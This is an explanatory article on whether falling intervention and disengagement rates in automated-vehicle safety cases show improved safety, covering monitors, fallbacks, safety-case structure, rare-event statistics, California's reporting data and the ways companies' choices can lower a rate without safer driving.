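# Do intervention rates in automated vehicle safety cases show improved safety?

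## Interventions, fallbacks and safety cases: the basic concepts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, at least within stated conditions. Developers count interventions, which are events in which a safety driver, remote operator, on-board monitor or fallback system overrides or replaces the ADS's planned driving. An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Some developers offer a low or falling rate as evidence that their vehicles are safe, but the strength of that evidence is disputed.

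The usual definition of an ADS comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation maintained by the engineering society SAE International. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes methods at the robotaxi company Waymo, quotes it together with the definition of the driving task. The task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. The conditions the system is designed to drive in, called its operational design domain, may be limited to certain streets, speeds, weather or hours. At Level 4 of SAE's scale, where Waymo places its system, the ADS must also cope by itself when something goes wrong, because nobody in the car has the duty to take over.

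### From a planned trajectory to a stopped vehicle

In an invented example, a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles per hour along a two-lane street where a delivery van has stopped with its doors open. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, computes a trajectory ten times a second. Each trajectory is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The latest one crosses the centre line to pass the van.

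Before the vehicle carries this out, a monitor gives the trajectory a score. The score might be a predicted probability of collision, the smallest expected gap to another road user, or the output of a learned feasibility check, which is a trained model that predicts whether the vehicle can safely carry out a planned trajectory or fallback. In this example it runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more danger. A cyclist comes into view beyond the van, riding towards the taxi, and the score climbs from 0.3 to 0.74. The developer has set the trigger threshold, the score at which the vehicle intervenes, at 0.7. The vehicle therefore discards the trajectory. (Engineers are still working out how to do this well in other machines too: Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, list intervention triggered by uncertainty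 among the immature parts of their field.)

The fallback is the response that takes over when the monitor has rejected the normal plan or the system can no longer drive normally. In a mild case, the taxi brakes behind the van and waits for the cyclist to pass, then the planner resumes the trip. If the score stays above 0.7 because a sensor has failed, the fallback has to end the trip with a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), in which the vehicle slows, signals and steers for the kerb.

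The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC). The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Express Terms* (2026), draft testing rules published in January, define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Under draft United Nations guidance, as summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The location is left fairly open, with examples ranging from stopping in the lane to finding the nearest parking spot. "Minimal" describes the aim of the manoeuvre, and a vehicle stopped in a live lane can still be a hazard to others.

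### Who intervenes, and what enters the count

In the same encounter, a safety driver might have seen the cyclist and braked at a score of 0.5, before the monitor triggered. This would be a disengagement, which is the end of automated control during testing, whether the system requested it or the driver chose to act. Drivers judge for themselves when to intervene, and their judgement varies with training, fatigue and the company's instructions about caution.

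California required companies to report disengagements for years but no longer does. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule covered any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rule counts only takeovers by a test driver because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must report every such takeover, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have followed. A takeover near a school because the driver felt uneasy, with everything working, no longer counts. The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and the duty to report begins 120 days later, in late August. The old and new series count different things, so they cannot be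 combined into one trend.

Automatic fallbacks involve no human, so the developer's own log is the natural place to count them. Someone still has to decide what counts as one intervention. If the score crosses 0.7, drops back for half a second and crosses again, the log may show one event or two. A regulator may never learn of a fallback in which the vehicle brakes and then drives on, unless it qualifies as one of the hard-braking events on which California now also collects data (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

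Developers can count attempted MRMs, completed stops or failures to complete a stop, and regulators differ on which to count. The UN text requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated" risk condition. According to an April proposal from SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN text requires no report when the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way. California instead counts immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs a person at the scene or a remote driver to drive it away. An MRM that ends in a parking bay is not an immobilization, nor is one that ends in the lane if the system later drives off on its own.

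Remote assistance differs from remote driving. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time, whereas a remote assistant supplies information or advice, such as that a lane is closed and the vehicle should go round the block, while the ADS keeps performing the driving task. Favarò and colleagues state that Waymo's remote staff only assist. Under California's definition, an assistant whose advice gets a stuck vehicle moving has prevented an immobilization, so the session is not counted as one. The state's rules do require the company's safety case to summarise what triggers a session and how quickly staff respond. Whether a session is an intervention depends on what the assistant does. Merely confirming the vehicle's plan is not an intervention, because it doesn't replace any part of that plan.

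The denominator of an intervention rate is as problematic as the count. Suppose a small fleet drives 1,000 miles in 50 hours, over 200 trips, with ten planning steps a second. Its monitors intervene in ten encounters, two of them on the same trip, and the score stays above the threshold for three seconds in each encounter.

| Exposure | What the developer counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 10 encounters with an intervention | 10 per 1,000 miles |
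| 200 trips (episodes) | 9 trips with at least one intervention | 4.5% of trips |
| 1.8 million planning steps | 300 steps with a score above the threshold | 0.017% of steps |

All three rates describe the same 50 hours. To convert one into another, a reader needs the average speed, the length of the trips, the planning frequency, the duration of each alarm and the way alarms cluster. Developers rarely have reason to print all of these beside a headline figure. The rates can also change independently. For example, a software update that shortens each alarm from three seconds to one cuts the rate per step by two thirds but does not change the other two. In a simulator, an episode may be a short scenario that testers picked for its difficulty. Without knowing how they picked the scenarios, a reader cannot tell whether an intervention in 4.5% of those episodes is better or worse than ten per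 1,000 miles of ordinary traffic.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a document in which a developer explains why a system is safe enough for a given use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to 1989, when British rules on major accident hazards required chemical sites to report in writing on their risks and how they controlled them. UL 4600, the standard reference for automated vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

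A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that links the two. A developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results, analyses or inspections can support each directly. Wagner and Carlan note that the arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises give some support to the conclusion but do not guarantee it.

Regulators now rely on safety cases. California's new rules require one, and so do the first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules are based on the safety case. A record of an earlier meeting, on GlobalAutoRegs, describes the drafts as relying more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Much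 therefore depends on whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims.

MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a British automotive consortium, gives a model of the structure. Its top claim is that the responsible parties have taken all appropriate measures to prevent a transport service from harming people. Separate lower claims cover the vehicle, its driver and passengers, and the roads and supporting services, with notes that define the intended use, foreseeable misuse and environment. MISRA warns that the top claim can fail even when all the lower claims hold, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw or because one organisation made a wrong assumption about another's work.

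A much smaller case will do for the invented taxi. The top claim is that the service is acceptably safe on the mapped streets of one district, at up to 35 miles per hour. Four claims support it:

- The planner seldom computes a trajectory that would lead to a collision.
- The monitor catches the dangerous trajectories that remain.
- The fallback takes the vehicle out of danger.
- Remote staff can attend promptly to every vehicle that needs them.

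The developer has measured ten interventions per 1,000 miles. This rate is close to direct evidence for the claim about remote staff. A hundred taxis each driving 100 miles a day would produce about 100 interventions a day, and the company can check whether its staff could handle that many, cautiously assuming that each one needs a person. The rate supports the claim about the planner only if the monitor detects nearly every dangerous trajectory. It gives almost no support to the claim about the monitor, because it leaves out the hazards that the monitor missed. It is not evidence about the fallback unless someone also records how the interventions ended.

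### Two kinds of threshold

A claim such as "seldom" needs a limit. In the ISO standards that Favarò and colleagues draw on, an acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is the value a developer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. Wagner and Carlan give an example from one of those standards, a maximum number of incidents per hour. Similarly, the acceptance threshold is the highest rate of an event that the safety case allows. It could apply to collisions, injuries or interventions. For example, the taxi company might commit itself to no more than eight interventions per 1,000 miles.

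The trigger threshold is different from the acceptance threshold, although both are often called simply "threshold". The trigger threshold is a setting inside the vehicle, so changing it changes what the vehicle does on the road, whereas changing the acceptance threshold changes only whether the measured result passes.

At ten interventions per 1,000 miles, the taxi exceeds its limit of eight. Suppose the score peaked above 0.8 in six of the ten encounters and between 0.7 and 0.8 in the other four. The developer raises the trigger threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. With the same roads, planner and monitor, the rate drops to six per 1,000 miles and the taxi passes. In the other four encounters, it now follows the trajectory it would previously have discarded. All four may have been false alarms, interventions in situations that would have ended safely anyway, in which case the passengers just get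 a smoother ride. But if one was the cyclist, the change has turned a successful intervention into a missed hazard, a situation that needed an intervention and did not get one. The rate is six in either case. A vehicle can therefore meet an acceptance threshold because its driving improved or because someone changed its trigger threshold, and most of the disagreement over intervention rates stems from this ambiguity.

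### What the rate is made of

A little arithmetic makes the point general. Divide the driving into situations, and let p be the share of them that need an intervention. Let d be the share of those that the monitor detects, so that the vehicle intervenes. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of the remaining situations in which it intervenes although it had no need to. Out of N situations, pN need an intervention and p·d·N get one; (1−p)N do not need one, and (1−p)·f·N get one anyway. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the intervention rate per situation:

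r = p·d + (1−p)·f

The rate per mile is r times the number of situations per mile, which depends on the traffic and on how the analyst divides the driving into situations.

The next table starts from one invented vehicle and lowers r in three ways, changing a single quantity each time.

| Vehicle | p | d | f | r | Missed hazards per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 10 |
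| Fewer situations need help | 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 1.4% | 5 |
| The monitor detects less | 1% | 45% | 1% | 1.4% | 55 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 90% | 0.55% | 1.4% | 10 |

The same fall in the intervention rate r can occur with half as many missed hazards, more than five times as many, or no change, because one equation with three unknowns can't determine any of them. Even a rate of zero could mean either that the vehicle never needs an intervention and has no false alarms, or that its monitor is disconnected.

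A developer also cannot read p, d and f directly from the log, because whether a situation needed an intervention depends on what would have happened without one. Once the taxi has braked for the cyclist, nobody can observe that outcome, so the developer has to estimate it by simulation or by having people review the recordings. Any error in the estimate carries over into p, d and f. Moving the trigger threshold usually raises or lowers d and f together, which makes it even harder to tell from r what has changed.

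Some people accept a falling intervention rate as evidence of safety. They argue that fewer situations call for an intervention as an ADS improves, and that the rate shows this improvement long before there are enough crashes to measure. Others argue that the rate is no evidence about harm at all, because it can fall for many other reasons, such as a less sensitive monitor. A third view is that the rate can support narrower claims, such as the one about remote staff, provided that the developer either holds the trigger threshold fixed or reports results at many settings, and also looks for missed hazards and compares the rate with direct measures of harm, such as collisions and injuries.

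## The case for treating a falling rate as evidence of safety

The case for intervention rates rests on crashes being rare and interventions being common. A small test fleet may go a year without a serious crash, so its engineers learn very little from the crash record. In the same year, its safety drivers may take control a hundred times. Each time, a driver judged that the system was not handling the situation. If the fleet keeps to the same routes and takeovers become rarer, the natural explanation is that the system now meets fewer situations it cannot handle. Those situations are the most likely to hurt someone once the driver's seat is empty, so fewer of them should mean less harm.

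Waymo made this argument when it published its California figures for 2018. The company wrote that a lower rate shows its cars are "getting better at recognizing and handling a wide variety of driving situations", including some that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime or never. It also called disengagements in new territory a good thing, because each one exposes a weakness that engineers can fix. These remarks are slightly in tension, since a company that seeks out difficult streets will raise its own rate. But if the rate falls anyway, that is stronger evidence of improvement than a fall on familiar streets.

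### The arithmetic of rare events

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety from crash records alone. Their simplest case is a fleet with a clean record. Suppose that an event has the same small chance λ of happening in every mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that would give so clean a record only 5% of the time:

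e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that its event rate is no higher than λ per mile, a fleet needs to drive about 3/λ miles without an event, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. For an event that happens on average once in 10,000 miles, the same calculation gives 30,000 miles, which those vehicles would cover in twelve hours.

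No real fleet will have a perfect record for long, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to estimate a rate to within 20%. That precision requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, events. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years.

The argument for intervention rates, however, concerns a change in the rate, which requires a separate calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has halved, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 49 events before the change and half as many afterwards, over equal distances. These figures come from the standard approximation for comparing two counts of random events. The table shows the results of all three calculations for Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks for human drivers and for an intervention that happens once in 10,000 miles.

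| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed for the 95% bound | Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles needed before, and again after, to confirm a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 64 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 26 million |
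| Intervention | 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 | 490,000 |

A developer can therefore detect a halving of the intervention rate after a total of about a million miles, which a test fleet can drive, whereas detecting a halving of the death rate would take nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the task becomes harder as the vehicles improve, because failures become rarer.

These calculations apply only to the event the developer counts. Driving thirty thousand miles without an intervention puts an upper limit on the rate of interventions, but not on the rate of deaths. The argument also needs a reason to think the two rates rise and fall together.

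### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers call counts of crashes and injuries lagging indicators, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking or disengagements. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, recommends using both in its *AVSC Best Practice for Metrics and Methods for Assessing Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which pairs safety outcomes with "predictive" metrics. The consortium intends these metrics as evidence to help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy a fleet and to monitor the fleet afterwards.

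The British research company TRL made a fuller case to the UK's Department for Transport in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022). The paper first repeats the RAND calculation for British towns, where 653 people died in 135 billion miles of traffic in 2019, and arrives at about 612 million miles without a death (the rule of three gives nearer 620 million). A hundred shuttles running without pause at 20 miles per hour would need almost 35 years to drive that far, and 1,132 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

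From this they conclude that regulators need leading indicators. Citing the AVSC, they say that leading events happen more often, so engineers learn faster and may reach statistically significant results earlier in a deployment. Engineers also don't have to wait for someone to be hurt. Developers update their software so often that a fleet is unlikely to have enough collisions between updates to show whether each one helped. A crash record built up over several years covers a mixture of versions, some of which no longer exist.

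Perren and colleagues list disengagements among a few indicators that a regulator could start using at once, alongside closeness to other road users, speed and acceleration, and traffic offences. They reason that a disengagement in service is a sign that something unexpected has happened and that the vehicle may be unable to continue safely. They want the company to record, for each disengagement, whether the vehicle reached a minimal risk condition.

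They caution that the correlation between leading indicators and actual harm "is yet to be established" and cannot be known before deployment. The evidence is weaker for disengagements than for some other indicators. Hard acceleration is correlated with crashes among human drivers, which gives some reason to expect the same of automated ones. Human drivers have no equivalent of a disengagement, so its link to harm currently rests on reasoning about what safe operation requires.

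TRL's report proposes testing whether an indicator detects real risk by having people examine every event it picks up. In the report's example, 10% of the events ended in actual harm such as a collision, 60% were clear risks such as near-collisions, and 30% were false positives. The indicator then supplies seven times as many informative events as collisions alone. If the 90% that did no harm had all been false positives, it would have added nothing. A developer could apply this test to its takeovers within months, although it would still have to assume that near-collisions and collisions have much the same causes.

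Perren and colleagues would also keep counting collisions, partly to check the leading indicators against them. A clean crash record takes decades to prove much, but if a fleet is far more dangerous than human drivers, its collisions will make that evident much sooner.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, most of the public evidence of this kind came from California. Claims Journal (2020) described the state's annual reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. People found the reports easy to read and came to see systems with few disengagements per mile as inherently safer. However, Traffic Technology Today wrote that the industry relied on the reports too heavily.

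The old rule in the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the vehicle detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a vehicle without a driver, the rule counted deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The California DMV's later account uses the broader phrase "any deactivation", so there is some doubt about what companies were counting.

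Every manufacturer with a permit to test on public roads had to report by 1 January each year, whether or not its vehicles carried safety drivers. The reports gave the miles driven, the number of disengagements, and the place and circumstances of each disengagement. They excluded private roads, testing in other states, simulation, systems below SAE Level 3, and vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer the technology commercially. The figures for a company with a commercial robotaxi service therefore cover only its test driving.

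California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (February 2026) covers December 2024 to November 2025 and was the last annual release before the state changed its rules. The figures below for three of the companies come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, an analysis of the state's data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The rates per 1,000 miles are calculated from the reported figures.

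| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.05 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.02 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.55 |

Waymo and Zoox both improved on the year before, but Nuro's rate roughly tripled from its 2024 level of 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one in 2,044 miles. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase. If the events were independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2.5 to 4 times. Consumer Watchdog, a critic of the industry, took the figures as a sign that Nuro's technology was not ready for the robotaxi service Uber planned with it. Its reasoning was the same as that of Waymo, which had treated a falling rate as evidence of safety.

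Comparing companies with each other gives weaker evidence than comparing each company with its own past. The California DMV states that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Zoox's figure also rests on only 20 events, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 39,000 miles to one in 99,000. When interventions become very rare, their rate is hard to estimate precisely, which is a smaller version of the problem Kalra and Paddock identified with deaths.

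The argument is most persuasive when applied to Waymo's figures for 2018. The company reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, down from 0.18 in 2017, or one in 11,017 miles against one in 5,595. It emphasized that the rate fell while its California mileage more than tripled, from 352,000 to 1.2 million. The rate already accounts for mileage, but the extra miles make the fall more certain. The rates and mileages imply about 63 disengagements in 2017 and 110 in 2018. On those counts, the 2018 rate was between 37% and 69% of the 2017 rate, a change that chance alone would hardly ever produce. Human drivers would cause about 0.013 deaths in 1.2 million miles, so deaths could not have been used to measure a change in safety over the same two years. Waymo did not rely on the rate alone, and said in the post reporting these figures that the technology needed "a wider array of data points beyond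 disengagements alone".

Over a longer period, Waymo's miles per disengagement have not risen steadily. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) put the figure at around 5,000 in 2016, four times better than in 2015. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 for 2020. In 2025 it was 19,234. Few people would conclude that Waymo's system drove worse in 2025 than in 2020. It is more likely that the test fleet was doing different work, but anyone who accepts this explanation also accepts that the rate is meaningful only when certain other conditions stay the same.

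### What has to stay the same

The formula for the intervention rate in the previous section shows what those things are. There, p is the share of situations that need an intervention, d the share of those that get one, and f the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives

r = f + p(d − f)

If d and f are constant, and d is larger than f (as it is for any monitor better than chance), then r can fall only when p falls. The share of missed hazards, p(1 − d), falls in the same proportion as p, but r falls by a smaller proportion. In the earlier example, halving p from 1% to 0.5% lowered r only from 1.9% to 1.4%, because the false alarms hardly changed. If a developer has kept everything else constant, the fall in r therefore understates its improvement.

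Comparing rates first requires a constant definition of what is counted. California's rule left room for judgement, and The Robot Report observes that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement. This matters less when a company is compared with its own past, provided its definition has not changed. One remedy is to count something physical, as California's new hard-braking reports do. In its February proposal, California DMV defined the event as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The state has stopped using disengagements but still aims to learn from frequent events. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with thresholds set by manufacturers and moving to common ones set by a regulator as data accumulate. A manufacturer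 can fit thresholds closely to its own vehicle and streets, which suits the monitoring of one fleet, whereas common thresholds make it easier to compare fleets.

Exposure must also stay comparable, which means similar streets, hours, weather and traffic, and a consistent unit of distance or time. California's total test mileage fell from over nine million to 4,498,066 in a single year, as SCVNews reported, and then rose above nine million again. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* adds that nine companies left the programme around the low point. Comparing statewide rates across those years would therefore mean comparing different fleets. Perren and colleagues propose that companies sort events by the conditions that affect risk and calculate a separate rate for each, typically over six to twelve months. They expect this to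 be easiest for a slow vehicle in a single known environment, where engineers know fairly precisely what normal driving looks like, which is why fixed routes appeal to people who hold this view.

An automatic monitor's trigger threshold also needs to stay the same throughout, because moving it changes d and f. If the developer has good reason to move the threshold, it can run the old recordings through the new setting and recalculate the earlier rate. This shows which alarms the new setting would have raised, but not what would have happened on the road after a different decision.

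Supervision is harder to keep constant. People monitored the cars for most of California's test miles, so d and f depended on the drivers' judgement. A developer comparing two years has to show that training, shifts and instructions stayed the same, or have the same reviewers judge a sample of takeovers from both. Removing the driver is a bigger change. Of the 4.5 million test miles in the low year, 552,895 had no safety driver who could step in early out of unease. A company shifting miles from testing with a safety driver to testing without one needs a separate rate for each, because its combined rate can fall even if the driving does not change.

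## The case against: what else can lower the rate

In California, the company that reported a disengagement rate also controlled nearly everything that must stay constant for a falling rate to show better driving. It chose the roads, instructed the safety drivers and decided which takeovers met the definition. The case against these rates doesn't depend on any company having abused this control, because someone who sees only the rate cannot tell whether these choices or better driving lowered it.

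*What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) found that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, reported one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the 2017 reporting year and one every 5,224 miles in the last three, a thirteenfold improvement. A spokesperson said this rapid improvement was why Cruise felt confident of deploying safely in 2019. Yet in both September and October, which fell within those last three months, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Over the whole year, it drove 26% of the state's test miles and had 21 of the 27 reported crashes. It averaged one crash every 6,270 miles, compared with one every 88,136 miles for Waymo.

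At least some of these crashes must have happened without a reported disengagement, and anyone following only the disengagement rate would have concluded that the fleet performed best that autumn. The figures do not prove that Cruise's cars were becoming more dangerous. The company drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in San Francisco, and a car rear-ended at a red light adds a crash but no disengagement.

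### A narrower definition

*California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (Brad Templeton, 2022) explains how much room the old definition of a disengagement left for interpretation. Driving software constantly checks itself and issues warnings of varying seriousness, and each team chooses which warnings should hand control back to the driver. Some teams also replay takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened otherwise. Templeton suspects that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to isolate the true safety events, and that the others may not have been. If so, a company could have increased its reported miles per disengagement several times over by changing which disengagements it counted.

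Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles. For the same driving, it also had a count of "necessary interventions", which Templeton believed were much rarer, but it had not published that count in a long time. Such a count depends on which takeovers a company considers necessary. If the company keeps only those in which its simulator shows contact, it leaves out a takeover where the car would otherwise have passed a cyclist with two inches to spare.

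The clearest documented change of definition is in California's revised rules, which replace disengagement reports with reports of immobilizations for driverless vehicles and of system failures for vehicles with a test driver. Companies must report the system failures every month, with the time, place and cause of each. The California DMV writes that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance, and that the reports captured "conservative safety practices" as well as actual failures.

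The industry supplied much of this reasoning. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), companies and others who commented on the first draft wanted reports of system failures to replace reports of disengagements, partly to avoid the burden of reporting harmless events, and the department agreed.

Developers had been making similar objections for years. In February 2020, Waymo said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver", according to Claims Journal. A year earlier, the company had presented its falling rate as a sign of progress. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial service, and suggested reviewing large volumes of raw video instead. Waymo had just reported 13,219 miles per disengagement, and Cruise's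 figure had risen 134% in a year. Because both companies had good results, it is hard to dismiss their objections as excuses. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, agreed with some of them but found others "disingenuous", since the companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement as fully as the rules required.

Because the new definition is narrower, most companies will report fewer events even if their vehicles drive exactly as before. The size of the drop depends on what each company treats as a malfunction. Suppose every component is working as designed, but the planner misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes. The permitted causes include software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that this takeover should count, but a company could call it a precaution and leave it out. The department can ask for details of any incident,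 but only if it knows the incident happened.

The new hard-braking reports depend less on judgement, but they cover only faster roads. The state reasoned that unexpected braking is more dangerous there and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. The reports therefore omit a hard stop for a cyclist on a 25-mile-per-hour street.

### Easier roads and missing miles

Mercedes-Benz reported 842 disengagements in 1,088 miles in 2017, and Bosch reported 598 in 1,454. These rates are very high, but Bosch told Bigelow that it was using its three California cars to test unusual situations rather than to complete an endurance run. A company could lower its rate by testing on quiet streets instead.

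A hypothetical fleet shows how strong the effect can be. Its cars need a takeover every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and every 2,000 miles in the city. In the first year, the fleet splits its driving evenly between the two, and in the second it does 90% of it in the suburbs.

| | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 55 | 3,636 |
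| Year 2, same driving ability | 180,000 | 20,000 | 19 | 10,526 |
| Year 2, twice as many takeovers needed on both kinds of road | 180,000 | 20,000 | 38 | 5,263 |

The rate improves almost threefold even though the cars have not changed. If the cars had become twice as bad everywhere, the published figure would still look 45% better.

In the best real example, the rate rose rather than fell. Waymo's miles per disengagement dropped sharply in the reports published in 2022. The company attributed this to its new Jaguar-based vehicle, but Templeton thought that a move from Silicon Valley to the harder streets of San Francisco might also have contributed. Waymo made both changes at once, so the reports don't show how much each contributed. A company that moved from San Francisco to the suburbs could see its rate fall without its cars becoming any safer.

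Miles can also go uncounted if a company moves its testing to another state. In 2017 Waymo's California mileage dropped to 352,545 as it expanded testing in Phoenix and elsewhere, while its nationwide total reached nearly two million. The California drop was at most 46%, not the 55% Bigelow reports, which would mean Waymo had driven more miles there the year before than all the companies in the state combined. According to Claims Journal, Arizona and Florida became testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure.

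Tesla kept its miles out of California's reports by telling the state that it was not testing self-driving vehicles there, since its "Full Self-Driving" software legally counted as driver assistance. Templeton, who used the software, guessed that its miles per intervention would have been among the poorer figures in the 2022 reports. He also noted that the California DMV had earlier refused to let Uber use the same exemption.

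The reports also excluded commercial service under a deployment permit, which can raise or lower a company's reported rate. A robotaxi service usually opens on the streets its cars handle best, leaving the test fleet with the difficult streets and a higher rate. The rate can fall if the commercial service takes the more troublesome miles instead, for example by running in dense traffic while the test cars drive in a quiet new suburb.

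### Pressure on the safety driver

Templeton's main complaint is that California, by publishing disengagement rates, made test drivers' caution look like failure and pushed companies towards unsafe practices. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), he argues that the state should measure how safe the testing is, since that is what affects the public, and leave the quality of the prototypes to the companies. Even a mediocre prototype may endanger nobody if its driver is alert and cautious.

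Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before leading Aurora, a driverless truck developer, described the same incentive to Claims Journal. He said that if a company or the public judges progress by disengagements, drivers will feel pressure when deciding what to do at a given moment.

Telling drivers to wait longer before taking over can lower the disengagement rate, just as raising a monitor's trigger threshold can. Suppose that over 100,000 miles drivers have 100 moments of doubt, and that the car would get through 95 of them unaided. Drivers who always take over at once produce 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles, and no crashes. If their employer tells them to wait another second, they take over only in the remaining five cases, and one of those takeovers comes too late to prevent a crash that the more cautious drivers would have avoided. The company now reports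 five disengagements, or one every 20,000 miles.

Urmson and Templeton both argue from incentives, and neither names a company that told its drivers to wait before intervening. The case that such instructions lower the rate is therefore weaker than the case for changes in the roads driven or in the definition of an intervention. But a company would have little reason to publish such an instruction, and the resulting drop in the rate would look the same as one caused by better driving.

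### Help from remote staff

Once a company removes the safety driver, most of the events that used to count as disengagements can no longer happen. Templeton points out that a driverless car can disengage only if its software reports a failure or a remote centre orders it to stop. Cruise reported no disengagements in its first 6,400 driverless miles in California. That was weak evidence of improvement in any case, because at Cruise's overall reported rate of one disengagement per 40,000 miles, the chance of seeing none over that distance was about 85%.

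Remote assistance can lower the disengagement rate without reducing how often cars need human help. When roadworks close a lane, a safety driver might have steered around them and added a disengagement to the report. Now the car stops and requests help, a remote assistant approves a path, and the car drives on in automated mode. This is not a disengagement, because automated mode never ends, or an immobilization, because the car can continue. If a company handles eight of every ten former takeovers this way, its reported rate falls by 80%, even though its cars need help as often as before.

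An outsider could detect this only by knowing how often remote staff help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for that figure, per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person changed the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of them work in the Philippines, and Futurism reports that the company says they give advice that the driving system can use or reject. Waymo withheld how often remote sessions occur as "confidential business information", according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. It claimed,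 without giving the rate, that improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help, according to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need*.

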